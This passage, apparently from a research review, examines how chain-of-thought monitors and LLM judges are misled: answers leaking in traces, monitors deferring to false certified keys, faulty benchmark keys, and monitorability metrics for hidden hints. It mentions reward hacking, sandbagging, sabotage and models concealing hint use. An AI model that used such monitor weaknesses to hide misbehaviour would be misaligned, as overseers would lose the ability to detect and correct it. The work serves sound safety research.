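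The researchers also recorded the segment in which the correct answer first appeared. For AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, a program searched for the correct number standing alone. For the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro and the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, a language model looked for a complete statement of the answer. The model's judgments matched the researchers' in all 100 cases they checked.

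The receivers solved between 16% and 46% of the AIME problems by themselves, but with a full trace their average accuracy came within 0.2 points of the stronger model's. The researchers also looked at the earliest point in the trace at which each receiver got the answer right, both when it had to answer immediately and when it could continue the reasoning first.

| Benchmark | First success before the complete answer appeared: receiver must answer at once | First success before the complete answer appeared: receiver may keep reasoning |
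|---|---:|---:|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | 77.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | not reported |

These percentages cover cases in which the stronger model was right and the receiver succeeded at least once. On AIME, a receiver that had to answer immediately almost always needed to see the answer in the trace, while one that could keep reasoning usually succeeded before the answer appeared. A trace that helps one receiver only by revealing the answer can therefore help another as a partial solution.

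The receivers could solve some AIME problems alone, so some of the early successes may not be due to the trace. The researchers therefore examined 494 partial traces that had turned a failure into a success without containing the answer. A language model classified 235 of them as mainly setting up an approach and 234 as supplying intermediate results, and the rest were unclear. This is good evidence that reasoning can help before the answer leaks. Searching the traces for the answer probably understates this help, because the correct number might appear earlier by coincidence, as an intermediate value.

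On the logic puzzles, receivers that succeeded before the complete answer appeared could already have seen part of it. A solution consists of many facts about who lives in which house. By their first success, receivers that had to answer at once had seen 82.8% of those facts on average, while those that could keep reasoning had seen 37.7%. On MMLU-Pro, the receivers already differed before they had seen any of the trace, so many early successes there probably reflect what the receivers already knew.

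The same experiment shows why agreement between receivers can be misleading. When four receivers had to answer AIME problems at once and agreed on two consecutive segments, the correct answer had already appeared in the trace 91.67% of the time. Their agreement was reliable largely because all four could read the same answer.

### Making the writer answer early

Researchers can also stop a model partway through its reasoning and make it answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence. Averaged over their tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of cases. In the rest, it gave the same answer throughout, including before it had written any reasoning. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens (words or parts of words) on average.

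The share of its reasoning that a model needs before its answer stops changing depends heavily on the task. In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025), the most common share was close to zero for factual questions from Natural Questions, about 80% for two sets of mathematics problems, and near 90% for GPQA and AIME.

A model may be able to answer early in its reasoning trace because it already knows the answer, so an early answer doesn't show that the text has leaked it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish knowledge from leakage by comparing three ways of predicting a model's final choice from a partial trace. They forced the model to answer, trained a probe on its internal activations, and gave the text to a monitor, Gemini-2.5-Flash. Only the monitor's predictions show what the text reveals. The monitor had to infer which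 option the model would choose without solving the question itself, and could answer "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

On MMLU-Redux, a collection of mostly factual questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence in one option stayed at or above 90% throughout. On one history question, the model wrote that it needed to recall a term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in the eventual choice was above 90% the whole time.

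On the harder GPQA questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise the contrast as the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on the factual questions and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a monitor reading the text does not always improve at nearly the same rate as a probe of the model's internal state, even on hard questions.

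A test of answer leakage can cut the trace while the monitor still outputs "N/A". Up to that point, the text hasn't revealed the conclusion to that monitor, even if the model has already reached it. The monitor is instructed to treat ruling out an option as evidence, so this method can also catch elimination, as in the pencil example. However, a stronger reader might infer the answer from the same text.

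A trace's style can also leak the model's confidence. DeepSeek-R1's consistently confident traces contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations and changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in its other traces. A reader could use this difference to judge how sure the model was, even with every mention of the answer removed. This difference may also help explain how TRACT can work without checking the reasoning.

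### Judges that read the reasoning and get worse

A judge can use much more of a reasoning trace than the last line and still judge badly. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked judge models whether they were certain that an answer was correct. The judges saw the question and answer, either alone or with the writer's full reasoning. Both conditions showed the answer, so the difference in judgments between them is an argument lift, though the argument includes any confidence the reasoning conveys.

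Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions from Natural Questions (NQ), and 23.2% of its answers were correct. Acting as a judge, the same model accepted 57.8% of the answers without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. All seven weaker judges accepted more answers after reading the reasoning, while the three stronger ones accepted fewer.

Tu and colleagues report mistaken acceptances as a share of all answers. The table converts their figures into shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers, first without the reasoning and then with it.

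| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 67% → 55% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 79% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 73% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 81% → 74% |

Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning to find errors. These judges did accept fewer wrong answers, which supports this, but they also rejected more right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, while its balanced accuracy fell by about 7 points. A judge that rejected everything would have been 76.8% accurate on this set, so becoming stricter was enough to raise accuracy. Of the four judges in the table, only DeepSeek-V3.1 became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and only slightly.

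The opposite illusion appeared on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B answered correctly 94% of the time. When the same model judged those answers, reading the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, but also raised the number of wrong answers it accepted from 12 to 26 out of 30.

Better writers also misled the stronger judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning for the NQ questions, seeing the reasoning raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate from 17% to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 12% to 63%. Testing a judge against a weak writer can therefore make the judge seem more reliable than it is. These judges are no longer among the leading models, but today's writers are stronger too.

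Tu and colleagues then inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, including one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. They used a different selection of NQ questions, on which 44.8% of the answers were correct. Placing the sentences at the start lowered the acceptance rate from 91.0% to 61.0% when Qwen3-8B was the judge, and from 48.6% to 18.4% when GPT-4o was the judge. Placing them at the end lowered the rates only to 86.0% and 39.2%.

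Irrelevant sentences at the beginning of the trace had the larger effect, so the judges were responding to more than the last line. These sentences had no bearing on whether the answers were right, so most of this response can't have come from checking the argument. Some caution is reasonable when a trace contains strange material, and the instructions told judges to say "uncertain" unless they were sure. Even so, DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1.0% of the answers when the irrelevant sentences came first, down from 24.4%. The judges had to give their verdicts without writing out any reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether working through the steps first would have made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

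## What happens when the monitor is given the correct answer

A monitor can also get the answer from outside the trace. Benchmarks come with answer keys, so researchers testing a monitor can easily show it the key alongside the solution. Someone monitoring a model on unsolved problems has no key. Yeadon and colleagues tested how well a score obtained with the key reflects a monitor's ability to check reasoning. They left the traces unedited and varied what the monitor knew about the correct answer.

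### The traces and the monitors

The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of 2,500 questions, many of which leading models still got wrong. The researchers kept 79 text-only physics questions that required several steps of reasoning and had an exact answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every question in numbered steps, which produced 237 traces. The researchers inserted no errors, so any mistakes in the traces are the models' own.

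Each trace has one label for whether the final answer is correct and another for the first step that states something false. Trying an approach and dropping it isn't an error, and neither is leaving out a justification, but a false claim is an error in either case. The second label marks the earliest false step even if a later one affects the answer more. For example, if step 2 misreads a height and an unrelated slip in step 7 determines the answer, the label is step 2.

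Physicists labelled 174 of the traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all the traces in a debate with GPT-5.5. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The two sides agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 79.3% of the time on whether the trace contained an error. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. Under the final labels, 130 traces were clean, 83 had a wrong answer and an error, and 24 were critical, meaning they reached the correct answer despite an error.

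Eight monitors, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5, judged the traces under four main conditions:

- **No answer:** the monitor saw only the problem and the trace.
- **Unverified answer:** it also saw the reference answer, described as possibly wrong.
- **Certified answer:** it saw the same answer, described as known to be correct.
- **Revealed later:** it saw its own verdict from the first condition, then the certified answer, and could revise.

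The instructions for the certified condition warned that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain an earlier false step.

### Detecting an error and finding it

| Average over eight monitors | No answer | Unverified | Certified | Revealed later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.712 | 0.796 | 0.783 |
| Exact location | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.418 |

Exact location is the share of the 107 faulty traces for which the monitor both raised an alarm and named the labelled step. When given a certified answer, monitors detected errors much more reliably, but they still failed to identify the first false step in most faulty traces.

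Giving monitors the certified answer reduced the share of faulty traces they missed from 38% to 17%, but it raised the share in which they blamed a step after the first error from 21% to 35%. This is consistent with monitors noticing a bad conclusion and working backwards, though the experiment can't confirm that they did.

Disputed labels explain some of the low location scores. On the 19 traces where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all agreed on which step contained the error, the exact-location score rose from 0.382 without an answer to 0.632 with a certified one. The answer therefore helped monitors locate clear errors as well as detect that an error existed.

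### A rule that reads no reasoning

Suppose we replace the monitor with a rule that flags a trace whenever its final answer differs from the certified one. The rule catches all 83 traces with wrong answers and misses all 24 critical traces, so it detects 83/107, or 77.6%, of the faulty traces. It flags none of the 130 clean ones. Its balanced accuracy is:

**(83/107 + 130/130) / 2 = (0.776 + 1) / 2 = 0.888**

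A rule that only compares the last line with the key scores higher than the monitors' average of 0.796 with the certified answer. It also beats the 0.844 that Fable 5, the best monitor, scored without any answer. Monitors given the certified answer caught 83.6% of the faulty traces, more than the rule did, but they also flagged about 24% of the clean ones.

The rule does well because most faulty traces in this set end in a wrong answer. The rule would have scored 0.75 if half of the faulty traces had ended in the correct answer, and 0.50, the same as guessing, if all of them had. A high score from a monitor that can see the key is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the faulty traces end in a wrong answer.

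### Errors behind correct answers

Certification raised the share of wrong-answer traces that monitors flagged by 29.9 percentage points. Weak monitors then flagged nearly as many of them as strong ones did. Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2% and Fable 5 flagged 98.8%, although their balanced accuracies without the answer were 0.528 and 0.844.

The share of critical traces flagged fell 8.3 points, from about 52% to 44%, with a 95% interval for the change of −19.6 to +3.0 points. The interval includes zero, so this doesn't establish that certification made monitors worse at finding these errors. But the top of the interval is a tenth of the gain on wrong-answer traces, so a comparable improvement is very unlikely.

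Certification also made monitors flag clean traces about 10 points less often. The drop on critical traces was similar, so certification mostly made monitors more likely to accept any trace that ended in the right answer. When Yeadon and colleagues scored only the traces with correct answers, balanced accuracy changed little, from 0.586 to 0.597.

The same pattern appeared when monitors gave a verdict before seeing the certified answer. After seeing it, they flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the critical traces they had passed. Compared with being asked to reconsider, seeing the answer also raised the rate at which they withdrew flags, by 41 percentage points on clean traces and by 19 on critical traces, where the flags were correct.

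A smaller result from mathematics is consistent with this. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions with human labels for each step. The model detected 93.5% of the errors when the final answer was wrong and 83% when it was correct. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, reports that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong, so the exact size of this gap is uncertain.

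A monitor that has to stop a model before it acts may not even see the model's own conclusion. To imitate this, Yeadon and colleagues showed monitors one step at a time and hid the later steps. Balanced accuracy fell to 0.614 and exact location to 0.196. Part of this drop may come from the procedure, because a monitor that judges every step separately has more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Swapping the certified answer

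Wrong-answer and critical traces may differ in other ways, such as how obvious their errors are. A second experiment therefore kept each trace the same and changed only the answer described as "known correct". It used seven of the monitors, leaving out Kimi K3 because its interface didn't allow the low-randomness setting used for the others.

In the first version, monitors saw a trace with a wrong answer, and the prompt presented that answer as correct. This was possible for 82 of the 83 wrong-answer traces. Monitors flagged these traces 65.9 percentage points less often than when the prompt gave the truly correct answer (95% interval 60.2 to 71.1), and 38.9 points less often than when it gave no answer. The false answer therefore made monitors miss errors they had caught unaided.

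In 177 cases, a monitor had named exactly the right step before seeing any answer. It then passed the trace in 2 of those cases when given the true answer, and in 98 when given a certificate that matched the trace's wrong conclusion.

The second version used 50 clean traces and told the monitors that a wrong answer, which another model had given to the same question, was certified correct. This raised the share flagged by 58.0 percentage points. In 165 of the 199 new alarms (82.9%), the monitor blamed an interior step instead of the conclusion. Because the traces were labeled clean, the monitors were naming faults that, according to the labels, weren't there. Inferring a fault somewhere in the derivation would have been reasonable if the certified answer had been correct. A monitor's complaint about a specific step is therefore weak evidence that it found the problem by checking that step.

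The table lists monitors by their balanced accuracy when they are not given an answer. The other columns give changes in the share of traces flagged, in percentage points.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy, no answer | Matching false answer, compared with true answer | Matching false answer, compared with no answer | Conflicting false answer, compared with true answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 0.525 | −19.5 | −18.3 | +20.8 |
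| Qwen3-32B | 0.528 | −56.1 | −23.2 | +45.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.540 | −74.4 | −24.4 | +72.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.595 | −81.5 | −58.5 | +66.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.632 | −79.3 | −26.8 | +72.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.795 | −72.0 | −57.3 | +63.3 |
| Fable 5 | 0.844 | −78.7 | −64.1 | +65.8 |

Strong monitors were also vulnerable. Without an answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1% of the wrong-answer traces and Fable 5 flagged 83.3%. With the matching false certificate, these rates fell to 26.8% and 19.2%, lower than any other monitor's rate without an answer. DeepSeek-V4 Flash changed least, but only because it flagged almost everything. In the main experiment, it flagged 94.5% of all traces without seeing an answer.

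### When trusting the answer is reasonable

The monitors' behaviour is defensible. Before a monitor compares answers, a trace has a 45% chance (107/237) of containing an error. If the certificate is reliable and the trace's conclusion matches it, the chance falls to 16% (24/154). If the conclusion doesn't match, an error is certain, since every wrong-answer trace in this set contains one. A monitor that finds only weak signs of an error in a matching trace is therefore often right to disregard them, especially since the prompt gave no reason to suspect the certificate was false.

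The defence is weaker for a monitor that has already found a specific false step. If a solution wrongly states that two eigenvalues are equal, a correct final answer doesn't make that statement true, and the monitor was told to find the first false statement. The certificate might still lead a monitor to recheck a doubtful diagnosis. But the diagnoses were right, so it is hard to explain by careful rechecking why 98 out of 177 were withdrawn.

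Even if every monitor used the certificate rationally, the score would reflect both how well monitors check a derivation and how well they compare it with an answer key. When nobody knows the answer, they can only check the derivation. The swap experiment shows how strongly monitors' verdicts on the reasoning depend on the answer supplied, but it doesn't estimate how they perform with reliable certificates.

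### How serious the hidden errors were

The result for critical traces is the least certain part of the study. There are only 24 such traces, and the lead author adjudicated the labels for 16 of them. The labellers also knew the reference answer, which could have made them overlook subtle errors in solutions that reached it. The swap experiment is less vulnerable to these problems because its main comparison depends on whether the final answer is correct, and the two labelling sides agreed on that most often.

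Most of the hidden errors also did little harm to the argument. Eight occurred in abandoned attempts or were corrected later in the trace, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors that didn't affect the answer. In one of those calculations, a model put the same wrong factor into two parts of an expression, and the two factors cancelled out.

The argument for the answer failed in only two traces. One was for the violin problem described earlier, and the other was for a problem about how many eigenvalues of a certain kind lie below 14. The model counted two non-zero eigenvalues because it believed they came in identical pairs. The two actually differ, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. A monitor that passed many of the other 22 traces may have missed false statements without missing anything important.

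Correct answers with inadequate support may be more common than two in 237 suggests. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that reach the correct answer by guessing, numerical search or a similar shortcut instead of the required derivation. Their detector, a panel of models, saw neither the reference answer nor whether the solution was correct. On hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of each model's correct answers. But for the three strongest models, the figure in physics was only 5.2%. The detector isn't very accurate, since it missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts identified and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean.

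The two studies also define a bad solution differently. The labelling rules for the physics traces allow a model to recall the right formula without deriving it, but Ren and colleagues would count this as a shortcut if the question was meant to test the derivation. A monitor that looks only for false statements would miss such cases whether or not it was given the correct answer.

None of the physics traces came from a model trying to evade a monitor, so the study can't show how often a monitor would miss deliberate sabotage. It does suggest that a monitor that relies on the answer key would be more likely to miss sabotage when the result looks correct.

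### False references in other studies

Some of the same researchers had already found that model markers defer to a false solution. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) asked five models to mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. Human markers provided the reference marks. The models marked the answers without a solution, with the correct solution, and with a false solution made by changes such as flipping a sign or doubling the main number.

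The average error of the models' combined mark, as a share of the marks available, was 0.127 without a solution, 0.083 with the correct one and 0.316 with the false one. With the false solution, there were five questions, each worth several marks, on which all five models gave zero to work that people had marked as fully correct. The models still ranked answers fairly well, with a rank correlation with the human marks of 0.772, compared with 0.849 without a solution. They were therefore still using some information about the answers' quality, even though their marks were often badly wrong.

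This is partly because the models were instructed to compare each answer with the supplied solution and to mark strictly. They were also instructed to credit a clearly correct alternative method, but a correct method that ends in a different number looks wrong if the model takes the supplied number as true. Even when the supplied solution was correct, it didn't reduce every kind of error. The number of answers that got full marks from all five models but zero from people fell from 13 to 2, while the number of opposite cases rose from 9 to 12.

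Judges don't always defer to the reference, however. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told 13 models to grade factual answers against a supplied reference, which was sometimes false. GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference was a randomly chosen false answer. It often rejected answers that matched the reference because they contradicted its own knowledge. With a more plausible false reference, accuracy fell only to 77.1%. Judges also followed the reference more often on questions about fast-changing facts, where their own knowledge was probably weaker.

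This helps explain the physics results. HLE questions are difficult, and the false certificates were wrong answers that leading models had reached, so a monitor couldn't easily reject them using what it already knew. But weak knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because Fable 5 had found most of the errors before it saw the certificate. In the study by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 lost less than three points with either kind of false reference, so newer models may be better at accepting what a prompt tells them to accept. That is the right behaviour when grading against a reference, but it is harmful when checking an argument.

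Access to direct evidence may not solve the problem either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could inspect a database after an AI agent had moved its contents. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but failed the run after seeing a false assessment attributed to an expert. It scored the run 0.70, compared with 0.99 when the assessment was absent.

### Faulty answer keys

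False certificates can also occur by accident. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 HLE physics questions and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective. They reported these errors and used corrected answers for the 14 affected questions that remained in the study.

Other audits have found more problems. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 98 HLE physics questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. The physicists attributed 86 of the failures to the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Some of the 86 questions were ambiguous or lacked necessary assumptions, while others had wrong reference answers. These 86 questions make up 43% of the original set of 202, and the physicists didn't audit the questions the model had got right.

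In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 HLE questions and could confirm only 668 as originally released. They revised 1,143 and left the other 689 as uncertain. On the questions where they corrected the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. Other benchmarks have faulty references too. *Checking the Checkers* reports wrong reference solutions for 11% of the programming problems in HumanEval.

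If a model solves a problem correctly but the answer key is wrong, the monitor is given a sound derivation that conflicts with the answer labelled correct, as in the second version of the swap. If this happened with 16 of 100 sound solutions, and the 58-point increase applied to them, the monitor would raise about nine extra false alarms. If the model reaches the same wrong answer as the key, the monitor is given a faulty derivation that matches the answer labelled correct, as in the first version. This is probably rarer, because two independent mistakes seldom lead to the same answer, but a widespread misconception or a memorised key could cause it.

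An evaluation may not reveal either failure if it uses the same faulty key to label the traces. It will label a correct solution "wrong" if the solution disagrees with the key, and a wrong solution "correct" if it agrees. The monitor's false alarms and mistaken approvals then count as successes, so deferring to the faulty key can raise its score.

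## Monitoring reasoning for misbehaviour

A misbehaviour monitor rarely has an answer key, but the conclusion may appear in the model's reasoning. For example, if a coding agent writes that it will recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs, the monitor can raise an alarm without reading the code. The monitor's instructions can also reveal the conclusion if they describe the misbehaviour so precisely that the monitor only has to look for a phrase.

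### Two views of an admission

One view is that monitoring exists to catch admissions. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, monitoring works only if the incriminating reasoning behind a harmful action appears in the chain of thought, in a form the monitor can read. The paper gives the example of a model writing that it wants root access to a user's computer and will trick the user into granting it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, equates monitorability with how far the reasoning "contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior". On this measure, Astra is less monitorable than OpenAI's earlier models. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI uses chain-of-thought monitors on its reasoning models and internal agents to detect reward hacking,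 exploiting a flaw in a task to earn a high score.

The other view is that admissions can inflate test results, especially if the test elicits confessions that ordinary use wouldn't. *When "Just Read the Chain of Thought" Fails* notes that current models have saturated existing monitoring benchmarks, because having a language model read the reasoning is often enough. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* presents nine tasks aimed at cases where the reasoning omits or misrepresents what drove the behaviour. Leading models with optimised prompts often did no better than chance on these tasks, and neither did human reviewers. The researchers looked for hard cases, so the tasks don't show how often monitors fail in practice.

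These views conflict only when someone uses a test score to predict how well a monitor will work elsewhere. The detection rate will be similar in real use only if agents confess about as often as they did in the test.

### Scoring a monitor when the cause is uncertain

Many monitorability tests use a planted cue as a harmless substitute for misbehaviour, and ask the monitor whether the cue influenced the model. If the cue is a hint that the answer is B, the difficulty is that the model might have chosen B anyway. Researchers therefore run the same question many times with the cue and many times without it. If p₁ is the share of runs that end in B with the cue and p₀ the share without it, then at least this fraction of the B answers with the cue must be due to it:

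**R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁**

The monitorability score compares R with F, the share of those B answers that the monitor attributes to the cue:

**Monitorability score = F / R, capped at 1**

Suppose the cue raises the share of B answers from 20% to 80%. Then R is 0.75, and a monitor that flags 60% of the B answers scores 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. If the cue raises the share only from 20% to 25%, R is 0.20, and a monitor that flags 20% of the B answers scores 0.20 / 0.20 = 1.00, the full score.

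This score doesn't count false alarms, so a monitor that flags everything gets a perfect score. The main metric of Guan and colleagues, g-mean², multiplies the detection rate by the share of negative cases that the monitor doesn't flag. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, omit the second factor. They argue that such experiments rarely identify true negatives, since a cue may have influenced a run even if the model didn't give the expected answer.

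Chance effects can also distort results. If a cue does nothing, about half of the questions will still appear to show a positive effect, and a monitor that correctly finds no influence will be penalised on them. Guan and colleagues found this problem in their results for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Late in training, one model had mostly stopped sandbagging on those questions, which made its monitorability appear to fall.

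The revised method runs each question 30 times with the cue and 30 times without. It uses 60% of the runs to find questions where the cue has a clear effect and the other 40% to score the monitor. If fewer than 10% of questions qualify, no result is reported. Under this rule, the sandbagging results from about training step 600 onwards were too unreliable to report, which removed the apparent decline.

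### What a MonitorBench prompt gives away

MonitorBench is a large collection of monitorability tests from 2026. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) used eight of its tasks, some adapted, to study looped models, which pass each token through the same layers several times. The study found no evidence that looped models are generally less monitorable than comparable ordinary ones. The paper also reproduces the instructions MonitorBench gives its monitors.

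In five of the tasks, the model's prompt includes the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. The monitor receives the question, the correct answer and the model's text. It must decide whether the text explicitly states the user's guess and uses it as a reason for a correct final answer. It must answer no if the guess wasn't important, the text never mentions it, or the final answer is wrong.

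Telling the monitor what the cue is makes its task much easier, because here it can just search for mentions of a guess. When nobody has planted a cue, the hard part is working out which of the many details in a prompt influenced the model.

Knowing the correct answer probably helps this monitor less than it helped the physics monitors in the previous section. The score counts only runs that a separate check has marked correct, so knowing the answer mainly stops the monitor from rejecting a run for a mistake the model didn't make. But the user's guess is always the correct answer in these tasks, so the monitor also knows what the user guessed. That could help it recognise reasoning that works backwards from the guess.

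The monitor still has to judge whether the model relied on the guess or merely mentioned it. In some traces, for example, the model solves the problem and then checks its result against the guess. But the instructions count only explicit statements, so a monitor that correctly inferred an unstated influence would have to answer no. The score therefore reflects how often models state that they used the guess and how well the monitor recognises those statements. It can't show whether a monitor would detect the influence when the model doesn't state it.

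*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) also describes a monitor that receives information about how researchers inserted the hint. This monitor has the harder task of judging whether the model would probably have chosen differently without the hint. It therefore gets credit for detecting influence that the model doesn't mention, although it still has information about what to look for.

Mentioning the cue in the monitored model's instructions can also change how often the model admits to using it. In one condition, Wang and colleagues told models not to reveal that they had used the guess. On the health questions, this raised the scores of all seven models in their comparison of looped and ordinary models, with Qwen3.5-2B's score rising from 34.4% to 84.4%. In sample traces from other tasks, the models discussed the instruction and named what they were supposed to leave out, which may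 explain the increase. The instruction also implies that the model will use the guess, so it may have increased actual reliance too. On the logic puzzles, however, six of the same seven models scored lower.

### Actions, reasoning or both

Researchers usually compare three monitors, all of which see the prompt. An action-only monitor also sees the model's answers and any tools it used, a reasoning-only monitor sees the chain of thought, and a full-context monitor sees everything. The table gives some of the scores that Wang and colleagues report for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small looped model, when it runs at its default setting and isn't told to hide anything.

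| Task | Action only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal judgment | 95.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Factual knowledge | 80.0% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Health | 4.2% | 55.5% | 57.1% |
| Safety | 4.1% | 28.5% | 31.7% |
| Logic | 1.1% | 73.2% | 83.4% |
| Science | 5.0% | 66.2% | 64.8% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 35.9% | 72.2% | 74.7% |

For a monitor that will see the actions anyway, the most useful comparison is between the full-context and action-only scores. The difference is equivalent to argument lift, with the action in place of the answer. Adding the reasoning raised the score by 38.8 points on average, but a single sentence in each trace admitting the misbehaviour could account for the whole increase.

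The actions add only 2.5 points, the difference between the full-context and reasoning-only scores. They can still be informative, because models often draft their answers while reasoning, so a reasoning-only monitor may already have access to most of the output. On the science questions, adding the answer slightly lowered the score, perhaps because of noise or because the extra text distracted the monitor.

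Comparing action-only with reasoning-only scores shows which source is more revealing for a particular task, but not what either adds to the other. The result depends heavily on what the task counts as evidence. One knowledge question asks what the Louvre was originally built as, and the cue states that it began as a medieval fortress. A good answer repeats this fact, so the action-only monitor can see the cue in it. On the health, safety, logic and science questions, action-only scores are low because the answer would have to mention that the user had made a guess, which answers seldom do. Actions can still be good evidence of other kinds of misbehaviour, such as an agent deleting a database.

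The safety scores may also be too low because of chance effects. Wang and colleagues ran each question four times per condition and kept every question with a positive effect, a rule that Guan and colleagues abandoned. The guess raised Ouro's success rate on the safety questions only from 53.7% to 68.1%, so the apparent effect on many of them could be due to chance.

### Hints that the answer leaves out

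In a larger study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 responses in which 12 open-weight models had chosen the wrong answer suggested by a hint. To compare the reasoning with the visible answer, Young searched each for keywords, such as "professor" when the hint quoted a professor's opinion.

| Where the keywords appeared | Responses | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
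| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The 55.4% figure is a share of all responses that followed a hint. Of the responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint, 63% left it out of the answer. Someone who read only the answers would find no mention of the hint in 67% of all responses that followed one, including those that mentioned it nowhere.

These figures show only where keywords appeared, since Young didn't run a monitor on the texts. Some keywords, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", also occur in ordinary reasoning, and the reasoning typically ran to more than 4,000 tokens, which gave many opportunities for accidental matches. Many answers, however, were a single letter. In one case, the hint claimed that someone had obtained the answer by accessing the answer key without permission. GPT-OSS-120B repeated this in its reasoning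 and then answered "B", while DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the unauthorised access in its answer. Leaving the hint out of a one-letter answer isn't necessarily concealment, because the format has no room for it, but a monitor that reads only such answers gets almost no information about whether the model used the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning can also omit a hint and still be faithful, because a written explanation has to compress a complicated internal computation. On their view, a missing hint may only show that the explanation is incomplete. They tested three small models with three kinds of hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. In many settings, however, replacing that reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases,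 so the text had affected the outcome. They also found that a hint could affect the answer partly through reasoning that never mentioned it.

They also measured how often at least one of several reasoning traces for the same question mentions the hint. If c of n traces that reach the hinted answer mention it, the chance that a random set of k includes at least one of them is:

**faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

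If 5 of 40 traces mention the hint, one random trace has a 12.5% chance of mentioning it, while a random set of 16 has a 94% chance of including at least one that does. With 16 traces, this chance reached almost 90% for Gemma-3-4B when the hint quoted a professor, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Extra traces made little difference for hints in metadata or visual markers.

This is a good argument against equating silence with unfaithfulness, but it is less reassuring about monitoring. A monitor has to judge the trace that accompanied the action, and an admission in another attempt doesn't help. Relatedly, Guan and colleagues care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitoring. A model that multiplies large numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4 has left out a step, but any competent monitor can fill it in. An unmentioned hint is harder to recover, because the monitor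 has to infer that the hint changed the answer.

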